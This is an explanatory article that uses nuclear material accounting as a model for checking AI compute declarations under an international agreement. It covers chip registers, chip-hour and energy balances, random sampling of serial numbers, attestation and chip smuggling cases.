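# Checking AI declarations against each other, on the model of nuclear material accounting

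## How nuclear material accounting works

Cross-checking AI declarations is a proposed way to verify an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might, for example, require a state to get approval before a very large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. The state would declare how many AI chips it holds, how much electricity they use, how many hours they were available and what they computed. A verifier, either an international body or a rival state, could test each figure against the rest, because a given number of chips can do only so much computing in a month and uses electricity to do it. No such regime exists, and the closest working model is nuclear material accounting, the bookkeeping inspectors use to check that states do not divert civil uranium and plutonium to weapons.

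Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that declarations are useful even from a state that lies, because they force it to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove than vague ones. For instance, Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

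### The material balance

To account for nuclear material, a plant's operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, and the IAEA decides which areas to use for its own accounts. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for the IAEA's agreements with most countries, sets two conditions for such an area, and the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* repeats them. Someone must be able to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, how much is inside it. An area can be part of a plant or several sites together. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

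Within each area the operator records every increase and decrease in a ledger. Adding these changes to the last measured stock gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be present. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, which means measuring or estimating everything actually on hand. The interval between two physical inventories is the material balance period, usually a year according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). The book figure minus the physical figure is "material unaccounted for," or MUF:

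MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − removals) − closing inventory

Receipts here include plutonium that a reactor produces on the spot, and removals include waste and radioactive decay. An invented plant that makes plutonium fuel might close its year like this:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 120.0 |
| Receipts | + 300.0 |
| Removals | − 290.0 |
| Book inventory at year's end | 130.0 |
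| Closing physical inventory | 128.8 |
| MUF | 1.2 |

The equation gives the size of the gap, 1.2 kg, but not its cause, which could be measurement error, powder stuck in the pipes, a clerical mistake or theft.

The next period opens at the measured 128.8 kg, so earlier discrepancies do not carry over into the new balance. A plant that lost 1.2 kg a year would be 8.4 kg short after seven years, although no year's balance would look worse than the first. The IAEA therefore also tracks the running total of MUF across periods.

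Smaller areas and more frequent balances do not make a slow loss easier to detect, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a software package that analyzes nuclear accounts. It cites work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, who showed that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, no series of short balances detects a loss better than one balance over the whole period when the pattern of the loss is unknown. The same holds for dividing the area into smaller ones. Smaller areas do help inspectors locate a loss, and the result does not apply to sudden removals.

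### Items and bulk material

How seriously to take a gap of 1.2 kg depends on the physical form of the material. "No measurement, except counting, is completely accurate," writes Shoman (2024) in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for the same software. Nuclear accounting distinguishes between material that can be counted and material that must be measured.

Most reactors and fuel stores handle only items, which are units such as fuel assemblies and drums that stay intact and that inspectors can identify one by one. A store that starts with 200 fuel assemblies, receives 40 and ships 30 should hold 210. If inspectors count 209, either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in an item area, and the IAEA investigates any other result. An operator could keep the count correct by replacing a real assembly with a dummy, so inspectors also check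 identities, look for signs of tampering and take radiation measurements.

Plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess spent fuel handle material in bulk, as gas, liquid or powder. Small pellets also count as bulk if nobody identifies them individually. Operators weigh, sample and analyze the material, and every step adds some error. Some material also stays behind in pipes, filters and equipment after the plant shuts down. Operators mostly estimate this "hold-up" from models, which are less certain than ordinary measurements. They therefore expect a nonzero MUF, which can be negative, meaning an apparent gain of material. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.5 percent in closing a balance. For the 300 kg that passed through the invented plant, that is 1.5 kg, so a MUF of 1.2 kg would be unremarkable.

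### How much, and how soon

A gap in the accounts matters more if the missing material is enough for a bomb. The objective of the IAEA's model agreement is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities," as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Both "timely" and "significant" are defined numerically.

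A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. They are fixed, while measurement error grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA expects an error of 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, so one standard deviation equals a significant quantity when throughput reaches 800 kg.

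Timeliness depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from pure plutonium compounds, one to three months from spent fuel and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. An earlier edition of its glossary, IAEA (2002), set the corresponding detection goals:

- one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium without substantial amounts of fission products, the radioactive by-products that build up in reactor fuel (plutonium already separated from spent fuel belongs here);
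- three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel;
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

The IAEA can allow itself more time to detect diversion in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. Even under the standard detection times, a state that started with plutonium metal could finish making weapon components well before a monthly check was due.

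Inspectors use the annual balance to detect slow diversion, where someone takes a few hundred grams at a time, adding up to 8 kg over the year. The balance would reveal the removal of 8 kg in one night too late, so inspectors also verify the inventory at intervals during the year.

### Checking the operator's figures

Every number in the balance so far comes from the operator, which a dishonest operator can exploit in two ways. It can remove plutonium and keep truthful books, in which case the missing amount ends up in MUF and may pass for measurement error. Or it can remove plutonium and still list it as present, which falsifies the closing inventory and makes MUF look normal. Only inspectors who measure the containers themselves can discover this second kind of diversion.

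They cannot measure everything, so they sort containers into groups of similar items and pick some from each group at random. Suppose that the 128.8 kg at the invented plant consists of 60 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, plus 8.8 kg in the process equipment. To get 8 kg out of the cans, a thief has to empty at least four. The IAEA calculates the number of cans to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

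where N is the number of cans, D is the smallest number that the thief must tamper with, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. With N = 60, D = 4 and β = 0.1, the answer is 27 cans for a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty one. A 50 percent chance takes 10 cans, and a 20 percent chance only 4. These are the three levels that the IAEA commonly uses.

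The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a bad can will recognize it. An inspector would notice an empty can but could easily miss one that is slightly light. If a thief took 0.2 kg from each of 40 cans, the same formula shows that checking four cans would be enough for a 90 percent chance of picking one the thief had touched, but the inspectors would have to tell 1.8 kg from 2.0 kg. They therefore divide the sampled cans among several methods. Baker lists some of the simpler ones, including counting, tipping cans to feel their weight, scales and radiation detectors. For the smallest shortfalls, inspectors send samples of the material to a laboratory.

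Both sides measure with error, so a small difference between the operator's and inspectors' measurements is little evidence of missing material. The inspectors test whether the differences are larger than known errors can explain, and they project the differences found in the sample onto the whole group. If two of the 27 sampled cans were empty, the inspectors would find 4 kg missing, which projects to about 8.9 kg across all 60 cans. Including that in the balance raises MUF from 1.2 kg to about 10.1 kg. The estimate is rough (the thief in this example took 8 kg), but it is far more than measurement error could produce, and the IAEA would investigate further.

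The sample has to be random, or the operator could steal only from cans it knew inspectors would not open. Some agreements explicitly provide for random sampling. Article 6 of Iran's (*INFCIRC/214*), for example, lists it as one way to keep inspections affordable.

### Seals and cameras

A measurement establishes only how much material was present on the day of the visit. After the inspectors leave, the operator could empty a can they have just weighed. A state could also borrow plutonium from a second plant during an inspection, so that inspectors count the same material twice. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting both plants at once, but they cannot stay at every plant all year.

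Inspectors use seals and cameras to detect whether material has been moved between measurements. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fiber-optic cable and logs each opening. Others have no electronics but carry a number and unique surface markings that make them hard to counterfeit. If the seal on a store is intact and the camera recorded no movement, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement instead of repeating it. For example, many reactors now run for about 18 months between refuelings, longer than the usual balance period, and inspectors accept the seal on the closed core in place of a count until the operator next opens it.

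The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accountancy the fundamental measure and gives seals and cameras a complementary role. The ranking matters when they disagree, because a broken seal does not prove that anyone took material. Seals also break by accident, so the material has to be measured again to settle the question.

### Correct and complete

All of these checks concern material that the state has declared. A declaration is correct if the declared material is there as stated, and complete if the state has left nothing out. The balance equation can support a judgment about correctness, but it has very little bearing on completeness, because each of its four terms is a quantity of material inside a declared area or crossing its boundary.

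Suppose the state in the fuel plant example builds a second plant in secret and supplies it with material that never entered the accounts. The declared plant's opening inventory, receipts, removals and closing inventory would not change, and its MUF would still be 1.2 kg. Better scales would not reveal the secret plant. It would affect the declared accounts only if it drew on a declared facility, for example by taking its spent fuel. A state has some room to avoid this, because under the standard agreement full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, rather than at the mine.

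The operator of a declared reactor could also put in undeclared uranium, irradiate it and take out plutonium that never appeared in any ledger. At some research reactors, the IAEA has a check that does not depend on the ledger. It measures the temperature and flow of the coolant, calculates how much power the reactor has produced, and uses the result to judge whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of plutonium.

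Secret sites were the more serious gap in inspections. The standard agreement obliges a state to place all its nuclear material under inspection, declared or not, but in practice inspectors concentrated on what states declared. Iraq had such an agreement but ran a clandestine weapons program. The IAEA acknowledges that the program's discovery showed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material. Baker finds that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although other means exposed the weapons programs, or the states gave them up, before any of them had produced a weapon.

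In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model additional protocol. States that accept such a protocol on top of the standard agreement give inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA looks for secret sites using tools that have little to do with bookkeeping, including satellite images, tips from national intelligence agencies, trade records, and cloths wiped over surfaces to pick up stray particles of uranium or plutonium.

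In its yearly conclusions, the IAEA treats whether a country's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use separately from whether the country has undeclared material or activities. According to figures that Hiroshima for Peace published in 2023, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For another 105 countries, it concluded only that the declared material did. It was still evaluating possible undeclared activity in 60 of these, and the other 45 had not brought an additional protocol into force.

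## Setting up an account of AI computing

Since 2023, several researchers have worked out on paper how parts of such an account could work for AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (the title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022), proposed a way to monitor training. Low-level software on each chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded run produces the saved copies. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors could then enforce rules such as a limit on the chip-hours used to train a model. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, whether it is working or idle.

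In the same year Baker described how to adapt nuclear accounts to chips. States would make sure that every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and tell an international organization where each one is. Chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centers, storage sites or destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could handle most of the verification, not as a policy recommendation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) likewise adapts the IAEA's itemized list of nuclear material into a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers, but rates its feasibility low because no existing body could compel companies to file one.

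A list of chips does not show what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "compute accounting," the closest counterpart to the nuclear material balance. The verifier estimates how much computing the known chips did and compares it with the amount that the declared work accounts for. If nearly all of it is accounted for, too little remains for a large secret project on those chips.

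Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the duty to declare into treaty language. Their draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt development of superhuman AI. It measures training runs in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs above 10^22 would need approval. States would have to:

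- submit a register of all larger chip clusters within 120 days, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval;
- keep counting broken chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction;
- report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, with its code, its data and an estimate of its size.

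The draft also lists methods that inspectors may use, including declarations of what the chips are running, power measurements, and reruns of declared work.

### What a balance can verify

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals, and a balance serves mainly one of them, 2.A.

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | What a balance contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared work took place as declared | Limits the spare computing available for faking records |
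| 1.B | The declared work complies with the rules | Nothing, unless the rule is a limit on computing |
| 2.A | Declared chips did no large undeclared work | A direct test |
| 2.B | The state has no large undeclared stock of chips | Indirect evidence, if the verifier can compare chip accounts with production and sales |

The test for 2.A works only if the verifier has also dealt with 1.A. An operator that declares a training run twice as large as the real one can use the excess declared computing to cover an undeclared second run, and the totals will still agree.

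A state that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so a very accurate balance at declared sites is of little use if the state can easily hide a data center. The state could also split a forbidden run equally between a declared site and a secret one, staying below the detection limit at both. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each subgoal, such as half the overall threshold.

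The choice of computing as the thing to account for comes from comparing it with the other ingredients of AI on two properties, how specialized each is and how much physical space it takes up. High-end AI chips are fairly specialized and fill large buildings. Training data and algorithms take up very little space. Skilled staff are easier to find than data or algorithms, but they do not spend all their time on AI, and many other people could acquire the same skills. Electricity has a large physical footprint but many other uses, so a verifier that tried to account for all of a state's electricity would have to look into its factories and homes. That problem mostly disappears at a known data center, where electricity is a useful check on the chips.

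### Four equations

The account has four layers: chips, energy, chip-hours and workloads, which are the jobs the chips run. (Baker and colleagues use "layer" differently, for six independent ways of verifying an agreement.) An invented data center, Site A, shows how the account's layers connect. It has 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips and closes its account every 30 days.

**Chips:** opening stock + received − removed = closing stock

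This is the nuclear book inventory with chips in place of plutonium. Site A starts the month with 100,000 chips, and none arrive or leave.

**Chip-hours:** chips × hours = declared work + idle + failed + unexplained

Thirty days have 720 hours, so Site A has 72 million chip-hours to account for. If chips had arrived or left during the month, each would count only for the hours it was there. The last term is the unexplained difference, the counterpart of material unaccounted for (MUF).

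**Energy:** site energy = chip-hours × average draw × power overhead

The average draw is the average power per chip over working and idle hours, including the chip's share of the server and network equipment. The power overhead, which covers cooling and electrical losses, is the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. If, for illustration, the average draw were 1 kilowatt and the overhead were 1.3, every million chip-hours would require 1.3 gigawatt-hours.

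**Training:** FLOP = chip-hours × peak rate × utilization × 3,600

The peak rate is the number of operations per second a chip could theoretically do, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful operations of the model. Baker and colleagues use the same relation in reverse. They divide the declared operations by the number of useful operations one chip could do in an hour, which gives the chip-hours the declared work would take.

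Site A declares one training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s), so at 40 percent it does about 1.424 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour, and the run takes 35.1 million chip-hours. The site spends another 30 million on inference, which means running finished models for users. The full account is:

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
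|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 |
| Declared training run | − 35.1 |
| Declared inference | − 30.0 |
| Idle or failed | − 6.9 |
| Unexplained difference | 0.0 |

The MIRI draft would prohibit this run, which is 50 times its limit. Site A therefore belongs to a state under a looser agreement that allows runs of this size if the state declares them and gets approval.

The peak rate depends on the number format, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP using 8-bit numbers, which the chips process at about twice the rate. If Site A trained its model in the 8-bit format at the same utilization, the run would take about half as many chip-hours. The operator would therefore have to declare the format too.

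Because the equations share terms, a false entry in one place creates discrepancies elsewhere. Suppose Site A's operator secretly used 5 million of the 72 million chip-hours for a forbidden run, enough for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The operator could list those hours as idle time, but chips draw much more power when training than when idle, so the site's energy use would be too high for the declared idle time. It could exaggerate the declared training run, but it would need code, data and results to match the larger figure. Or it could leave nearly 7,000 chips off the register, but inspectors might find them in the server racks, and the chips would still draw power.

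### Entries computed by difference

The IAEA warns against computing an entry in the accounts by difference, which means entering whatever amount is missing instead of measuring it. The invented fuel plant had a MUF of 1.2 kg. If its operator had never measured the plant's waste and had recorded the missing 1.2 kg as extra waste, MUF would have been zero even if the plutonium had been stolen.

The same mistake is likely with idle time. An operator knows how many chips it has and which large jobs it ran, so it can most easily calculate idle time by subtracting the jobs from the total. Site A's 6.9 million idle or failed chip-hours are exactly what remains of 72 million after training and inference. If the operator calculated the figure this way, the balance is not evidence of anything, because it would still close if the chips had been idle or broken for only 1.9 million chip-hours and had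 spent the other 5 million on the secret run. But if the verifier obtained the 1.9 million from separate evidence, such as power meters on the servers and repair records, 5 million chip-hours would be unexplained.

An operator can also hide chip-hours by understating utilization. If Site A's true utilization was 45 percent, the declared run needed only 31.2 million chip-hours, and declaring 40 percent lets the operator hide another 3.9 million. Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software, so the verifier needs its own estimate of the utilization the declared run should have achieved.

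A verifier should be suspicious of a balance that comes out at exactly zero every month, because errors in separate measurements rarely cancel out. Site A's account comes out at zero only because its figures are invented.

### Choosing the area, the period and the size threshold

An accounting area is the site or group of sites for which the verifier draws up one balance. A single data center is the natural choice and meets the two conditions for a nuclear area, since its chips arrive as deliveries, its power comes through a limited number of connections, and its operator schedules the work. If each hall had its own meters, separate accounts for each hall would help locate a mismatch. If a developer spread one training run over several data centers, the verifier would have to combine their accounts or divide the run's FLOP among them. Baker and colleagues treat chips in different places as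 one cluster if a single organization controls them.

The MIRI draft would simplify the boundaries by concentrating AI chips in fewer, declared facilities. It also calls on states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, because mixing the two could make it harder to verify how the chips are used.

The owner of a data center often rents it out. Baker and colleagues want both cloud companies and AI developers to declare the ownership and use of large clusters. A verifier could then compare the hours the cloud company says it supplied with the hours its customer says it used, although a match would be weak evidence if one government controls both parties.

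Developing a leading AI model takes only months, so an annual account like the nuclear one could close long after the developer had finished a forbidden model. A monthly account could close in time to interrupt many runs, but it would require more paperwork, and more runs would cross from one period into the next. For a run that crosses periods, the operator would enter in each account only the operations done within that period. Unused chip-hours do not carry over as plutonium does, so the chip-hour account starts afresh each period. A hidden run could still extend over many periods, so the verifier would need to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours, as the IAEA does for MUF.

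The smaller the training runs an agreement is meant to catch, the smaller the clusters it has to include. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost all of Site A's capacity for a month, or 5,000 chips for about 19 months. An agreement concerned only with runs of that size could safely ignore clusters of a few hundred chips.

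Baker and colleagues cover work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users and partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from statistical noise. The MIRI draft sets much lower limits on training, so it covers every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult.

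Inspectors would have to examine more chips as the threshold falls. Shavit calculated that, in a world with 10 million H100-class chips, they would need to examine about 6,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, they would need to examine 2.4 million. Shavit also points out that companies have already sold many chips that governments may be unable to locate, which limits how small a run any system could reliably detect.

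### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips, like fuel assemblies, are items that can be counted one by one, so an honest operator's count should be exact. They are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while uranium comes from many sources.

Chip-hours are more like powder in a fuel plant, since the verifier has to estimate them and should expect some error. But inspectors can reweigh a can of plutonium if they doubt its weight, whereas a chip-hour can't be measured again after it has passed. The chip looks the same whether it spent the hour training a model or doing nothing, so the verifier can only consult records from the time or rerun part of the declared work. Meters and logs have to be in place before the accounting period begins, because gaps in them can't be filled later.

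Diversion also works differently with chips than with plutonium. Someone who steals plutonium has to get it past the plant's cameras and radiation detectors, but an operator can misuse chips without moving them or breaking a seal. The operator gains a trained model, which is a file. Shavit notes that a developer could copy the file undetected and run the model on consumer hardware. Inspectors may be able to recover missing plutonium, but discovering an illegal training run after it has finished does not undo it. Baker adds that inspectors of AI would have no obvious counterpart to the stray uranium particles that can reveal a secret enrichment plant.

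Others object that AI chips have too many legitimate uses for the methods of arms control. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write, "Sarin has no civilian use; a GPU cluster trains medical models and cyberweapons." (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) Uranium, unlike sarin, does have civilian uses, and the same type of centrifuge can enrich it for a reactor or a bomb. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by measuring how enriched the uranium is. They could not measure a chip in a comparable way, because useful and dangerous models can require the same hardware and differ only in their code and data.

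This matters less for the balance itself, which is meant to establish how much computing a state did. The verifier has to judge separately whether the result is dangerous (subgoal 1.B). An agreement that limits FLOP avoids much of that judgment, but only by using the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

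AI chips also do non-AI work, such as climate modeling. Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring until inspectors can reliably tell this work from AI work, and the guarantee would then cover only the remaining chips. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other types of processor or rerunning samples of it. Site A's account would need a separate entry for this work, with its own evidence. Otherwise, the site could use "other work" as another way to account for missing hours.

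Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point to the speed of change. They expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997. In an AI account, this would most directly affect the significant quantity. Unlike the fixed figure for plutonium, it would have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

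## Checking the chip inventory

The chip count is the first entry in Site A's account, and the available chip-hours are calculated from it. To check the declared 100,000 H100s, a verifier could trace chips from the factories to the racks where they run, comparing records at each step.

| Records compared | What a gap could mean | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Parts supplied and chips made | Secret production | Rejected parts, parts in storage |
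| Chips made and chips shipped | Theft or undeclared sales | Unsold stock |
| Chips shipped and chips registered | Smuggling, or owners hiding chips | Chips in transit, resales, late paperwork |
| Chips registered and chips found on site | Chips removed or replaced with dummies | Repairs, clerical errors |

### From the factory to the register

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory.

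Each chip of a given model contains a fixed number of memory stacks, so memory deliveries limit how many chips a packaging plant can have finished. Suppose a model needs six stacks, the memory makers report delivering 660,000, and the plant declares 100,000 finished chips. Those chips used 600,000 stacks, and the other 60,000 are enough for 10,000 more chips. Some will still be in the storeroom, where inspectors can count them. Others will have gone into chips that failed testing, which the plant should have kept or recorded as scrap. If the plant can't account for the rest, it may have made chips it didn't declare.

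Chip and memory makers could also understate their output together. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, monitoring the materials that factories buy, and setting up permanent checkpoints at factory gates. An entirely secret factory would need specialized machines, some of which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory couldn't currently produce leading AI chips.

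The next step is to compare chips made with chips shipped. The research group Epoch AI used press reports to make a rough estimate of this balance for the H200, the H100's successor. One report, on the limit for exports to China, implied a total of about 2 million H200s. Another put unsold stock at about 700,000 at the start of 2026, which is consistent with 1.3 million shipped. These figures are rounded, and an error of 5 percent in the total would be 100,000 chips, as many as Site A has. A verifier with the manufacturer's own records could make a much more accurate estimate.

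Chips are harder to track once the manufacturer has sold them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how chips can pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. They propose tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records, but rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents.

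Forgery is less of a problem if the verifier can compare records that two parties keep separately. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for harmless reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port. Investigators can use the gap to decide which route to examine, but it doesn't establish how many chips moved along that route.

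Shipping records can also differ from what is actually in the data centers. Press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows that none did. A register with a location for every serial number would let inspectors ask to see particular chips instead of arguing about totals.

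### Sampling serial numbers

At Site A, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 are missing or have been replaced with dummies. Each pick then has a 99 percent chance of landing on a genuine chip, and the chance that n picks all do so is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip, this has to fall to 5 percent:

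n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The inspectors therefore need to check 299 chips. If only 100 chips are bad, they need about ten times as many:

| Missing or substituted chips | Share of Site A | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is the method Baker uses for chips. It allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, so it slightly overstates the number of inspections needed. Without repeats, the last figure would be about 2,950. The sample size depends almost entirely on the share of bad chips, so finding a 1 percent shortfall among a million chips would also take about 299 inspections.

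A sample of 299 has only a 26 percent chance of revealing a shortfall of 100 chips, but inspectors might not need to detect such a small shortfall immediately. While 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in a month, 100 would need nearly ten months. By then, ten monthly samples of 299 would have had a 95 percent chance of revealing the shortfall, provided the operator couldn't put the missing chips back before each visit. Inspectors should therefore wait until they are on the floor to reveal which serial numbers they will check.

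A missing chip is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove cheating. If an honest operator had recorded the wrong location for 100 chips, a sample of 299 would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. The operator should get a short time to produce the chip or the repair record, and inspectors can draw a larger sample if it doesn't.

Baker estimates that if there were 2.5 billion AI chips worldwide, far more than today, inspectors would have to examine a sample of 58,000 a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation that used 100,000 chips. For the same chance of detecting one that used 10,000 chips, they would have to examine 580,000 a year. Baker roughly estimates that nuclear inspectors examine 140,000 items a year, so the work would be on a similar scale.

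Sampling from the register can only reveal that declared chips are missing. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to pick chips from the racks and look for their numbers in the register. Baker would also have them count the chips in server rooms, search rooms that supposedly contain none, and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Neither sample would include undeclared chips kept elsewhere, although their electricity use might reveal them.

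### Identifiers and dummy chips

As with the plutonium cans, sampling works only if inspectors can recognize a fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

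If inspectors recognized only half of the dummies they examined, they would need to check 598 chips instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding at least one of 1,000 dummies. If they only read the stickers, and the forgeries were good, checking more chips wouldn't help.

A better test, called attestation, uses the secret cryptographic key built into each advanced AI chip. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a response that only its key could have produced. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using attestation as confirmation. The chip has to be switched on, and the test is reliable only if the key is well protected. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.

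Inspectors could also direct an employee with a camera around the site instead of traveling there. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use AI to fake the video, so inspectors should give unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. They rate a remote inspection as less effective than an in-person visit.

They give a higher rating to random return requests, in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. They expect this to add little to the normal work of replacing faulty chips. Staff at a US supercomputing center with 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, Site A would replace about 450 chips a year. Occasional requests would add little to that, but a full sample of 299 chips would add about two-thirds. Return requests are therefore better suited to spot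 checks than to verifying a whole site.

### Repairs, transfers and borrowed chips

An operator could report working chips as broken and then use them elsewhere. If Site A reported 2,000 failures in a year instead of the expected 450, inspectors would want to see the failed chips. But they shouldn't rely heavily on the expected figure. It is based on a failure rate of 0.45 percent among 1,056 chips, which is only about five replacements a year, and a larger site with different cooling or workloads could have a quite different rate.

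The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting broken chips until they are certified as destroyed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips cheaply to give owners a reason to hand them over. Baker would either have inspectors watch the destruction or require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete.

Seals would work well for chips awaiting destruction, spare chips and crates in transit, because people rarely need to open these. Cameras are more practical for working servers, where a seal would break at every repair. Site A replaces 450 faulty chips a year, so its staff would break about 37 seals a month for those replacements alone, and inspectors would have to recheck each server.

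When chips move between sites, the shipment recorded in one site's account should match the receipt recorded in the other's. Suppose Site A sends 2,000 chips to Site B on the last day of the month and they arrive two days later. Neither site has them at the end of the month, so the verifier needs a third account for chips in transit. If only 1,950 arrive, the missing 50 stay in that account until someone explains where they went.

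Baker would put cameras and location trackers on the vehicles. Sites would also have to keep chips for a minimum time after receiving them. Otherwise, an operator could always say that the chip an inspector asked for had just left. In the MIRI plan, international inspectors accompany major transfers.

Operators could also borrow chips from another site for an inspection, as they could with plutonium. Suppose Sites A and B each declare 100,000 chips but have only 199,000 between them. If inspectors visit A on Monday and B on Thursday, the operator could truck 1,000 chips from A to B in between and relabel them. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites at once and stopping all shipments before choosing the serial numbers to check. Within each site, Baker would station inspectors at room exits to check anything that leaves. Attestation would expose the relabeling, since a relabeled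 chip still has its old key.

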